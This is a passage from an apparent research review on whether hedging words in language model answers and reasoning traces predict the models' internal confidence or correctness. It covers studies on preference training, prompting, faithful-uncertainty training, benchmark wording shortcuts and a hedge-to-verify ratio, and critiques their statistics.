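- Suppressing them in puzzles where the model had hedged correctly reduced the share of hedged answers from 99% to 0%.
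- Suppressing the 20 strongest features for certainty had no effect on answers that were rightly certain.

Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that this model defaults to wording that expresses certainty, and that a small group of features has to override this default to produce a hedge. If other models work the same way, a missing hedge is weak evidence of confidence, because it may only mean that the override failed. But they tested one small model with its reasoning mode switched off. They also defined uncertainty by what the puzzle text leaves open, so the experiment doesn't show that these features follow how consistent the model's repeated answers are.

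### Why the link changes

#### Preference training

Many chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people dislike hedges, the chatbot can learn to drop them without becoming more confident.

Zhou and colleagues found signs that training on human preferences discourages hedging, using models and data from before 2024. GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than boosters without this training, but more boosters than hedges with it. An openly available reward model gave plain openings such as "It's" an average score of 4.03, openings with boosters 0.82 and openings with hedges −1.86. In the human preference data used to train it, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones.

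That last difference is small, and people may have rejected some of the hedged texts because their content was worse. People also slightly preferred plain texts to texts with boosters, so the data show that they disliked hedges, not that they liked emphasis. Still, the three findings are consistent with each other. The details of preference training differ between developers and between model versions.

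#### Prompts

Instructions in the prompt can change how often a model hedges. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 2% of answers contained hedges with a plain prompt, compared with 15% when the prompt asked for a level of certainty. The share with boosters rose more, from 0% to 24%.

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a student project, tested three small commercial models on 50 factual questions and 50 opinion questions. One prompt invited caveats and another demanded a straight answer with no "maybes". On a scale from 0 to 4, the average hedging score fell from 2.38 with the first prompt to 0.43 with the second on opinion questions, and from 0.81 to 0 on factual questions. A language model assigned the scores, and a human rater gave exactly the same score for only 67 of the 100 answers checked. The project didn't measure internal confidence, but a demand for a straight answer is unlikely to make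 a model much surer of its factual answers.

Prompts meant to make hedges more faithful can have the opposite effect. Liu and Cohan told four models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this approach brought a model's wording, as human readers would judge it, closer to its confidence. In all four models, the MICs of different markers became more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, D-AvgCV fell from 0.29 to 0.13, so the choice of hedge indicated less about the model's confidence. When Gani and colleagues tried similar prompts on reasoning models, accuracy improved but average cMFG\* hardly changed.

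Models may hedge badly partly because they have trouble choosing the right words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models describe simulated predictions with phrases from a fixed list, such as "very likely". The models chose poorly matched phrases even when the prompt included the exact figures to describe. A model that knew its own confidence perfectly might therefore still hedge badly.

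### Training models to hedge faithfully

The best evidence that wording can become informative comes from Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their method separates knowing the confidence from finding the words:

1. The model learns to write a numerical confidence score after each sentence. During training it answers each question several times, and it earns a higher reward when its scores match how consistent those answers are.
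2. The model also predicts how well its scores match. Among answers with good scores, training gives more weight to those for which this prediction was accurate.
3. A second language model rewrites the answer, using hedges that correspond to the scores.

They trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested on ten. The table gives the average cMFG\*, with two earlier methods for comparison.

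| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Special prompt (MetaFaith) | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Training on hedged examples (FUT) | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| New method, numerical scores | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| New method, hedged text | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. Even with the special prompt, the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 were less faithful, scoring 0.70 and 0.61.

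The high cMFG\* here is unlikely to come mainly from constant, moderate hedging, although such hedging can produce a high score. On the dataset used for training, Liu and colleagues found that stated and internal confidence matched about equally well at all confidence levels. The original models did badly at the low end, where they were too confident.

The results therefore show that a system can produce hedges that follow its internal confidence, but not that ordinary chatbots do so, and the gains from prompting alone were modest. The hedges in this system are translated from numbers that the model has already written. When those numbers are available, they are a better measure than a hedge count, which can only lose information, particularly when the second model varies its phrases to suit the audience. If only the final text is available, the lexicon has to contain the phrases that the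 second model uses.

### Rechecking a threshold

Suppose a company sends any answer with more than one hedge per 100 words to a human reviewer. The company chose this threshold because the model had lower internal confidence in answers above it. That relationship may not hold with a new model version, a different system prompt or a move from trivia to legal questions, so the company has to test it again after each change.

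The test can be fairly small. The company takes 200 questions from actual use, records the hedging rate of each answer, and samples 20 further answers per question to estimate confidence. These invented results show what might happen after an update:

| Version | Average confidence above the threshold | Average confidence below it |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| New | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The model was much less confident in the answers above the threshold than in those below it with the old version, but the difference in average confidence is only 0.06 with the new one. If 40 of the 200 answers are above the threshold and confidence has a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. Moving the threshold might help if the new version simply hedges more. If no threshold separates more confident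 answers from less confident ones, the company should stop using hedges for this purpose.

Recording the share of answers above the threshold is also useful and takes little work. A sudden jump after an update is a sign that the link may have changed, but a stable share doesn't prove that it hasn't, because the model may now hedge different answers. The full test requires generating 4,000 more answers each time and deciding which of them contradict the originals. It also requires a model that still runs, so nobody can use it to check hedge counts from a retired model's transcripts.

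## Predicting correctness from surface features of answers and explanations

Catching wrong answers doesn't require measuring a model's internal confidence, since researchers can use an answer key to check whether hedged answers are wrong more often. But a feature can predict errors for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty, such as the kind of question or the way a benchmark's makers worded its answers, and it may then fail on new material.

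### Hedge counts as a reason to abstain

Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, tested whether a model should decline to answer when its response contains many hedges. They counted the hedges in each response with a published lexicon and called this count In-Dialogue Uncertainty. They tested Llama 2 models from 2023, both before and after training on human preferences.

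The comparison measure is semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same thing. It is higher when the answers are spread over more meanings. The table gives the AUROC of both measures for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Questions | Hedge count, before | Semantic entropy, before | Hedge count, after | Semantic entropy, after |
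|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| SciQA (science) | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| CoQA (about a given passage) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no, with inference) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

On average, the hedge count predicted correctness barely better than chance, with or without preference training. It matched semantic entropy on StrategyQA, but on CoQA the preference-trained models tended to hedge more when they were right, so withholding the hedged answers would have slightly lowered the accuracy of the rest. The hedge count also did worse than the probability the model gave to its answer, which needs only one output and averaged 0.67 for the preference-trained models.

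The scoring rule may have hidden some of the link between hedging and correctness. Tomani and colleagues marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer, a rule they checked against human judgments. An answer that hedged by listing alternatives, such as "It could be Venice, or perhaps Florence," would therefore be marked correct if the reference answer was Venice.

The hedge count was much better at recognising questions with no answer, such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. Its AUROC was 0.69 before preference training and 0.75 after, while semantic entropy scored 0.60 both times. A threshold on the count caught about half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly refused 10% of the answerable ones. Whether this is good enough depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If they made up 100 of 1,000 questions, the threshold would catch about 50 of them but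 also refuse about 90 answerable questions.

Part of this success may come from length, as with any raw count, because a model may write more about a question it can discuss but not answer. The result also doesn't show that hedges indicate wrong answers, because the researchers sorted questions, not answers.

Hedges were little help in detecting harmful responses. On two sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, the number of hedges scored 0.51 and 0.41 for the preference-trained model, while the probability of the response scored 0.78 and 0.99. In these experiments, preference training made hedges a better sign of an unanswerable question, but not of a wrong or harmful response.

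*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a similarly weak link between correctness and unprompted hedges. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, yet a three-level code for the wording predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.56.

These percentages imply that about 17% of all answers contained a hedge and 44% were wrong. A reviewer who checked only the hedged answers would therefore find a quarter of the errors and miss the rest. Checking the same number of answers at random would find only 17% of the errors.

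The study also included incomplete questions, which left out what they referred to. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption about the missing information or said that it was missing. The success of hedge counts on unanswerable questions in 2024 may therefore not extend to questions that only lack context.

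### Explanations of classroom labels

A short answer may have no room for a hedge, but a model's explanation of its answer gives researchers more text to analyse. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations can be used to detect wrong labels. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled what teachers were doing in 63 transcripts of school mathematics lessons. The models chose from six "talk moves", including Restating (repeating a student's words), Revoicing (paraphrasing them) and Pressing for Reasoning (asking students to justify an answer).

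The prompt asked for a concise explanation only when a talk move was present. The researchers excluded 518 labels that lacked an explanation, which left 30,300. They counted a label as correct if it matched the label trained mathematics educators had given the same utterance. The study covers talk moves that models wrongly reported but not those they missed, because models gave no explanation when they reported no talk move.

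#### The classifier

Ahtisham and colleagues turned each explanation into a list of word weights called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form, the weight of a word is

weight = occurrences in the explanation × log(number of explanations / number containing the word).

A word that appears in nearly every explanation, as "teacher" probably does, gets a weight close to zero, while a rarer word such as "verbatim" gets a higher one. The researchers used 3,227 of these weights as surface features to train classifiers that predict whether a label was correct. They trained the classifiers on 24,190 explanations and tested them on 6,110. The best classifier was a random forest that combined the predictions of 100 decision trees.

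| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F-score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.854 | 0.830 | 81.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.764 | 0.867 | 0.812 | 78.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.783 | 0.832 | 0.807 | 78.5% |
| Logistic regression | 0.806 | 0.797 | 0.802 | 78.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.798 | 0.780 | 0.789 | 77.4% |

Precision and recall here measure how well a classifier identified correct labels. The figures imply that about 54% of the test labels were correct, so accepting every label would give an F-score of about 0.70. The random forest's 0.83 is therefore a smaller improvement than it looks, but still a useful one. The figures also imply that it rejected about 76% of the wrong labels, and that about 82% of the labels it rejected were wrong.

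However, some of this success may come from recognising which talk move an explanation describes. If models are usually right about one move and usually wrong about another, a classifier can do well without judging individual explanations. The general classifier had an F-score of only 0.15 for Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas, and a separate random forest for that move raised it to 0.46. Separate classifiers scored 0.48 for Pressing for Reasoning and 0.78 for Restating.

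The random forest's F-score was above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3 but 0.75 for Claude. The F-score also depends on how many of a model's labels were correct, so Claude's lower score doesn't necessarily mean that its errors were harder to detect.

Another concern is that Ahtisham and colleagues randomly assigned explanations to the training and test sets, so GPT-5's explanation of an utterance could be in the training set and Claude's explanation of the same utterance in the test set. The classifier could then benefit from seeing words specific to that utterance during training. Putting all explanations from the same transcript in one set would prevent this.

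#### Which words carried the signal

The words most useful for separating right labels from wrong ones mainly describe what happened in the lesson:

| Talk move | More common with correct labels | More common with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | verbatim, repeats, exactly | clarify, rephrase, confirm |
| Pressing for Reasoning | justify, because, explain why | share, thinking, thoughts |
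| Pressing for Accuracy | precise, specific, term | check, confirm, correctness |
| Getting Students to Relate | classmate, peer, react | connect, link, interaction |

If an explanation describes a teacher as rephrasing a student's answer, the label Restating is probably wrong, because it requires repetition. A classifier can learn to detect this mismatch even if the model had no uncertainty about its label.

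The researchers also scored the explanations with four groups of LIWC words:

| Group | Examples | Result | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentativeness | might, could | more common with wrong labels | < 0.001 |
| Insight | think, realize | more common with wrong labels | < 0.001 |
| Causation | because, therefore | 0.18 per 100 words with correct labels, 0.12 with wrong ones | 0.015 |
| Differentiation | but, however | 1.63 per 100 words with correct labels, 1.74 with wrong ones | 0.212 |

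Ahtisham and colleagues describe wrong explanations as five times more likely to rely on hedging, and interpret the hedging as an expression of the models' uncertainty. But their main example doesn't support this interpretation well. In an explanation for a wrong label, Gemini described a teacher as clarifying that "the measurement might not be the whole volume". The "might" is part of the teacher's point about a floating object, not a comment on Gemini's choice of label. The same explanation also contains "because", which is supposed to signal correctness.

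Insight words have a similar problem. The researchers see them as signs that a model is describing its own thinking instead of evidence. However, LIWC counts "thinking" as an insight word regardless of who is doing it, and in the researchers' example of a wrong label for Pressing for Reasoning, the word refers to the students' thinking.

Causal words are too rare to explain much of the classifier's success. If an explanation has about 20 words, a rate of 0.18 per 100 words means one causal word in every 28 explanations, and a rate of 0.12 means one in every 42.

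The published results don't show how well the LIWC scores alone would predict correctness, or whether the random forest needed hedges at all. The researchers removed English stop words, very common words that text classifiers often ignore. A widely used list, in the software library scikit-learn, includes "may", "might", "could" and "perhaps". If the researchers used that list, the classifier reached its score without the most common hedges. But the list also includes "because", which is one of the marker words above, so it is unclear which words they removed. The evidence that hedges correlate with wrong labels is reasonably good, but most of the signal seems to have come from words about teaching.

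Explanations of correct labels were also shorter than those of incorrect labels for most talk moves. The exception was Getting Students to Relate, perhaps because a good explanation has to mention the teacher and two students. Flagging labels with long explanations as likely errors would therefore work for most moves but not for this one.

### Hedging before a changed answer

Hedges might also indicate whether a model will keep its answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested this in a study of answer switching that covered seven models and 2,052 questions from 57 subjects. When given an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option, Qwen3.5-35B changed 17.5% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B changed 97.3%.

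The original answers that models later abandoned were longer and had a higher hedging rate than the ones they kept (p < 0.005). All the original answers were correct, so this difference relates to whether models kept their answers, not whether the answers were correct. The lexicon was the broad list described earlier, which includes many words of contrast, so the extra "hedges" may come from answers that compared several options.

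Differences between models could also produce this result. Suppose one model always writes 3 hedges per 100 words and abandons 97 of 100 answers, while another always writes 1 and abandons 18 of 100. Hedging then doesn't predict which answers either model will abandon. But when the two models' answers are pooled, the abandoned ones average 2.7 hedges per 100 words and the others average 1.1.

The subject of a question could have the same effect. The models abandoned 20.9% of their answers on elementary mathematics and 80.8% on moral disputes. Explanations about moral disputes are more likely to contain "however" even when the model has high confidence in its answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues describe their word counts as correlates, not causes. To test whether hedging itself predicts instability, a researcher would have to compare abandoned and kept answers from the same model in the same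 subject.

Wording after the challenge is easier to interpret but less useful. When models switched, their responses had about six times as many phrases such as "I was wrong" and "good point" as when they didn't, but these phrases mostly reflect a change already visible in the chosen option. A long response was a bad sign before the challenge but a good sign after it, when responses that kept the original answer averaged about 1,800 characters and those that changed it averaged about 1,150.

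### Benchmarks whose wording gives the answer away

A surface feature can predict correctness even when no model's uncertainty is involved. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) showed this with TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. In the version they used, a model chooses between one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. The benchmark supplies both answers, so their wording can't reflect the confidence of the model being tested.

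Namjoo and colleagues computed six features of each answer:

- the number of negations, such as "no", "not" and "nothing"
- whether the answer begins with a negation
- the hedging rate
- the number of words
- the average word length
- the type-token ratio

The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, to predict which answers the benchmark labels as true. Its input did not include the questions. In cross-validation, which tests a classifier on data left out of its training, it classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. The researchers kept both answers to a question on the same side of each split.

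The classifier relied mostly on negation. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. This is because the benchmark asks about myths, and the right answer is often that nothing happens. The classifier can use this pattern without any facts about the myth.

The true answers have about 0.5 hedges per 100 words and the false ones about 0.2, so treating hedges as signs of error would tend to rank the false answers above the true ones. For example, the true answer about the largest animal in Loch Ness is "probably the European eel", while the false answer is the monster. The lexicon also includes "usually", "often" and "approximately", which careful writers use to make a statement accurate.

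Hedges are also rare here. At these rates, roughly one true answer in 20 and one false answer in 60 contain a hedge. The hedging rate alone would therefore have an AUROC only slightly different from 0.5, and the classifier's AUROC of 0.715 is not evidence that hedging predicts truth.

### Checks for shortcuts

#### Remove features one at a time

A classifier's overall score doesn't show which of its features matter, so Namjoo and colleagues repeated the TruthfulQA test, removing one feature at a time and then groups of related features. The changes in the table were calculated from unrounded scores.

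| Removed | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.715 | |
| Number of negations | 0.641 | −0.074 |
| Average word length | 0.690 | −0.025 |
| Hedging rate | 0.707 | −0.007 |
| Number of words | 0.709 | −0.005 |
| Negation at the start | 0.714 | −0.001 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.718 | +0.003 |
| Both negation features | 0.592 | −0.122 |
| Word count, word length and type-token ratio | 0.674 | −0.041 |

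Removing the hedging rate reduces performance about a tenth as much as removing the number of negations. A paper that reported only the 0.715 figure and described the features as "hedging, negation and length" could easily lead readers to overestimate how much hedging contributes.

Removing features one at a time can also be misleading when two of them overlap. Dropping the feature for a negation at the start lowers performance by only 0.001, because the number of negations contains most of the same information. Dropping both lowers it by 0.122, much more than the two separate losses combined. It is therefore worth also removing related features together.

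#### Compare with length alone

Differences in answer length can explain nearly all of the success of surface features in predicting correctness. In the HaluEval QA benchmark, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. The six features reached an AUROC of 0.973 there. Removing the three features related to length and variety lowered it to 0.544, while removing the hedging rate made no difference.

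Such a flaw can spread when researchers reuse data. HaluBench, another hallucination benchmark, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, and the six features reached 0.971 on those. A method that appears to detect hallucinations on both benchmarks may only be detecting long answers.

Length explains less of the result on MedHallu, a set of medical answers, where word count alone scored 0.710 and all six features together scored 0.821. A study of hedging should likewise report the AUROC of word count alone, of hedging alone and of the two together, to show whether hedging improves prediction beyond what length provides.

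#### Test on another dataset

Surface features that predict correctness on one benchmark often fail on another. Namjoo and colleagues trained their classifier on TruthfulQA and tested it on two new sets of 131 questions, each with a true and a false answer. A language model wrote the answers, and the researchers checked them against sources. For one set, they told the model to write naturally about neutral topics. On that set, the classifier picked the true answer 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

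The classifier was wrong on all 131 questions in the other set, which reversed the usual pattern. The true answers were short, plain statements, while the false ones were longer, began with a negation and contained a hedge. For a question about Napoleon's height, the false answer begins "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards" and the true one gives his height as average for his time.

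The score of zero shows that the classifier had learned nothing about truth, but it doesn't predict how the classifier would do on ordinary text, because this set is a deliberate worst case. Using embeddings doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The researchers trained nine classifiers on representations from language models, using the same TruthfulQA answers, and five did worse than guessing on the reversed set.

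#### Balance the wording

Researchers can also remove the shortcut from the data. Namjoo and colleagues developed a procedure for sets of paired answers:

1. Score each pair by how strongly its wording fits the overall pattern, such as more negations in the true answer. Features that the classifier relies on more count for more.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score, retrain the classifier and repeat until its AUROC is no higher than a chosen limit.
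3. Put back any removed pairs that don't push the AUROC above the limit.

With a limit of 0.53, the procedure kept 476 of the 790 TruthfulQA pairs and lowered the AUROC to 0.528. Fourteen language models ranked in much the same order on the smaller set as on the full one (rank correlation 0.915). But the procedure changed the mix of topics, keeping only one of ten questions about politics and all nine labelled "subjective". Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that it also guarantees little about features other than these six.

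This procedure is less suitable for testing whether a model's own hedges predict its errors, because it would remove the differences in hedging being studied. A better approach is to sample several answers to each question from one model, pair a right answer with a wrong one of similar length, and compare their hedging rates. The topic, the difficulty of the question and the model's general style are then the same for both answers, so they can't explain a difference in hedging.

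Pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question can only come from questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. They also can't show whether hedging identifies hard questions, which may be its main practical use. If hedging predicts errors across questions but not within pairs, it may still help a reviewer decide which questions to check, but it won't help them choose between two answers to the same question.

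## Predicting correctness from hedging in reasoning traces

A model may write thousands of words of reasoning before a one-line answer, and the reasoning can contain doubt that the answer leaves out. Suppose a model writes "Maybe it's Sydney, or perhaps Canberra. Let me check: parliament sits in Canberra" in its trace, then answers without a hedge that the capital is Canberra. Another trace might contain the same first sentence but no check, and lead to an equally unhedged answer of Sydney. Both traces contain the same two hedges, but the model resolves its doubt only in the first.

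Traces seem to contain information that final answers lack. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) had models complete an answer from several intermediate points in a trace, and found that the final answer was more likely to be right when these intermediate answers agreed with one another. If traces contain more hesitant words when the intermediate answers disagree, counting those words would be a substitute that avoids the extra computation of collecting the answers.

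However, hedges may predict errors partly because they reflect how hard the question is, and not only how the reasoning went. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained classifiers on hidden states. After only a few tokens of reasoning, the classifiers could predict well whether the eventual answer would be correct. The model has generated little reasoning by then, so the classifiers may mostly detect the question's difficulty.

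Counting hedging words also requires readable text. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that many of the 14 models it covers often wrote partly illegible traces, especially on harder questions. A lexicon will therefore miss some of the reasoning on the questions that models are most likely to get wrong.

### Words that go with wrong answers

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) searched the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for signs of error. Newer models have since replaced both, but the complete traces of both were available. The models answered 4,428 mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult benchmark that covers many subjects.

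The researchers calculated the hedging rate as the share of sentences with at least one hedge. Their lexicon includes "might" and "perhaps", but also "should", "usually" and "almost", which often express something other than doubt. The last column below gives an approximate AUROC calculated from each correlation, assuming hedging rates are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers.

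| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Correlation between hedging rate and correctness | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.59 |
| HLE | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| HLE | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.54 |

More hedging was weakly associated with more errors in all four cases, though for Claude on HLE the association could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The median hedging rate was about 20% on HLE and 10% on Omni-MATH. Because HLE answers are both more hedged and nearly always wrong, pooling the two benchmarks would make hedging look like a much better predictor than it is on either one.

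#### Individual words

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also calculated a relative accuracy for each common word:

relative accuracy = accuracy of answers whose traces contain the word / average accuracy on the benchmark.

Averaged over the four combinations of model and benchmark, this was 0.59 for "complexity", 0.67 for "guess", 0.70 for "stuck" and 0.72 for "hard". Ordinary hedges were less informative, at 0.77 for "probably", 0.80 for "possibly" and 0.91 for "could". None of the four most informative words is in the researchers' hedging lexicon or in the two published lists from 2026 described earlier.

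The same word can also be linked to different accuracy in different models. On Omni-MATH, the relative accuracy of "guess" was 0.42 for DeepSeek and 0.80 for Claude, so traces containing the word led to a right answer about 30% of the time for DeepSeek and about 55% for Claude.

Length distorts these figures because a long trace is more likely to contain any given word. On Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by about 6% for DeepSeek and 3% for Claude with each additional 1,000 words of reasoning. This may be why "an", "on" and "be" are among the words associated with errors in all four cases, each with a relative accuracy of 0.96 or 0.97. Only "so" was associated with higher accuracy in all four, and that could be chance. The researchers conclude that signs of uncertainty are easier to find than signs of confidence, but length could produce some of this difference.

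Length is unlikely to explain the result for "guess", because DeepSeek's traces containing the word would have to be nearly 7,000 words longer than average for it to do so. After adjusting for length, Wang also found more hedges in wrong traces on one of two tasks.

Some words may predict errors because they are common in difficult types of problems, rather than because they express the model's doubt. "Positions", "constraints" and "combination" are among the 25 words most consistently linked to errors. They are common in discrete mathematics, where DeepSeek got 58% of the problems right, compared with 78% in algebra.

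#### From words to predictions

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict correctness from the 25 words. They also tried a simple rule that marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five words most strongly linked to errors. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient between predicted and actual correctness on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance.

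| Method | Omni-MATH | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Omni-MATH | 0.354 | 0.263 |
| Network trained on HLE | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Five-word rule | 0.305 | 0.215 |
| Stated confidence | 0.065 | 0.085 |

Adding the hedging rate to the 25 words did not noticeably improve the predictions. The five-word rule predicted correctness almost as well as the network, and anyone can apply it with a text search.

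The rule's usefulness depends on how often the model is right. On Omni-MATH, the rule accepted 69% of right answers and 39% of wrong ones, so if a model is right 71% of the time, about 81% of the accepted answers would be right. On HLE, it accepted 56% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones, so if a model is right 9% of the time, 14% of the accepted answers would be right.

The researchers also appear to have chosen the words using all the traces, including those in the test sets, which would make the results look somewhat better than they should. Training on one benchmark and testing on the other doesn't solve this problem, because they picked words that correlated with errors on both.

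The comparison with stated confidence, the percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is, is also unfair because Vanhoyweghen and colleagues turned each percentage into a prediction by flipping a weighted coin. An answer with 90% confidence had a 90% chance of being predicted correct. This discards most of the information in how confidence ranks the answers. If a model gave 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one, a cut-off at 90% would separate them perfectly, but coin flips would give an expected coefficient of only about 0.17.

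### The ratio of hedges to checks

A measure that doesn't subtract for resolved doubt would give the two Canberra traces the same score. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, try to tell such traces apart by also counting phrases that suggest the model is checking its work.

#### Building the dictionaries

Because models differ in how they express doubt, each gets its own dictionary of hedges and its own dictionary of checking phrases:

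1. Four language models each list 50 words that speakers use when uncertain and 50 that they use when testing an answer. Each model does this five times.
2. A word stays if it appears in at least three of a model's five lists, for at least three of the four models. A filter based on embeddings removes words unlike the rest and ranks the others. The top ten become the seed words, such as "possibly", "maybe" and "seems" for hedges, and "check", "verifying" and "prove" for checks.
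3. A program collects every sequence of one to three words that appears in at least 9 of 90 traces from the model under study. Nobody has to mark these traces as right or wrong.
4. An embedding model compares each sequence with the average embedding of each set of seed words. A sequence clearly closer to the hedges goes into the hedge dictionary, one clearly closer to the checks goes into the other, and the program drops the rest.

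The method uses embeddings only to build the dictionaries. It then scores a trace just by counting phrases, so the score is a surface feature.

The process involves some labels and manual curation, although Pandey and colleagues describe it as free of both. They set the cut-offs in step 4 separately for each model by inspecting the candidates. They also chose ten seed words because this number gave the best average AUROC in their tests, although other numbers lowered it by less than 0.01. The cut-offs matter more, since multiplying them by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 made the AUROC of the ratio vary by 0.126.

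#### Calculating the ratio

With h hedges and v checking phrases in a trace,

hedge-to-verify ratio = h / (v + 1).

A higher ratio is supposed to mean more uncertainty, and the 1 prevents division by zero. These two invented traces have the same number of hedges:

| Trace | Hedges | Checks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 / (0 + 1) = 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 / (3 + 1) = 1 |

By this ratio, B is much less uncertain, but the ratio doesn't reflect what the checks found. "Let me verify this" counts the same whether the model then confirms its result or finds a mistake and gives up. Order doesn't matter either, so a trace that expresses doubt after three checks scores the same as one that expresses the doubt first and ends with the checks.

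Length still affects the ratio, especially when there are no checks. If A were twice as long, with the same rates of hedging and checking, it would have 8 hedges and a ratio of 8. Doubling B would give 8 hedges and 6 checks, and its ratio would rise only from 1 to 1.14.

The full method combines the ratio with stated confidence. Because the two are on different scales, it converts each to a number of standard deviations from its average:

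fused score = (average ratio − ratio) / SD of ratios + (confidence − average confidence) / SD of confidence.

Suppose the average ratio is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the average stated confidence is 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the model states 95% for A, the fused score is −2 + 1 = −1. If it states 85% for B, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. B therefore ranks as more likely to be right, although the model stated lower confidence in it.

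#### Do hedges always count against an answer?

The formula assumes that hedges suggest a wrong answer and checks suggest a correct one. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, found the reverse for internal confidence in a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They added "So, the answer is" to the end of each trace, measured the probability the model gave to the option it chose, and used a regression to relate that probability to word sequences in the trace. "Maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, while "double check" and "make sure" were associated with lower confidence. In a Llama model trained the same way, "perhaps" was also associated with higher confidence, but so was a sequence containing "double check".

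These results concern the model's confidence in its choice, not whether the choice was right, so the ratio could still predict correctness. But they suggest that anyone applying the ratio to a new model should check whether each count rises or falls with correctness on some labelled answers.

Ozaki and colleagues then tested whether the phrases affect confidence by telling models either to avoid or to use the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. In the Qwen model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.334 to 0.318 when told to avoid the phrases and to 0.312 when told to use them. Because both instructions reduced the gap, it is hard to attribute the improvement to the phrases themselves. In the Llama model, the instruction to avoid them cut accuracy from 62.0% to 25.1%, so suppressing hesitant wording can also damage the reasoning.

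### How well the ratio ranks answers

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice or similarly constrained questions: GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (300 varied reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (300 questions from many subjects). They had full reasoning traces from Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 14B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but only summaries of the reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since superseded the Qwen3, Claude, Grok and Gemini models.

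The table gives the average AUROC over the 21 combinations of model and question set.

| Score | All | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio and stated confidence (fused score) | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Ratio | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Trace length | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

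The ratio did about as well as asking the model how sure it was, and combining the two clearly helped. The combined score also beat semantic entropy (0.741), which requires ten answers per question, and two methods based on embeddings of repeated answers.

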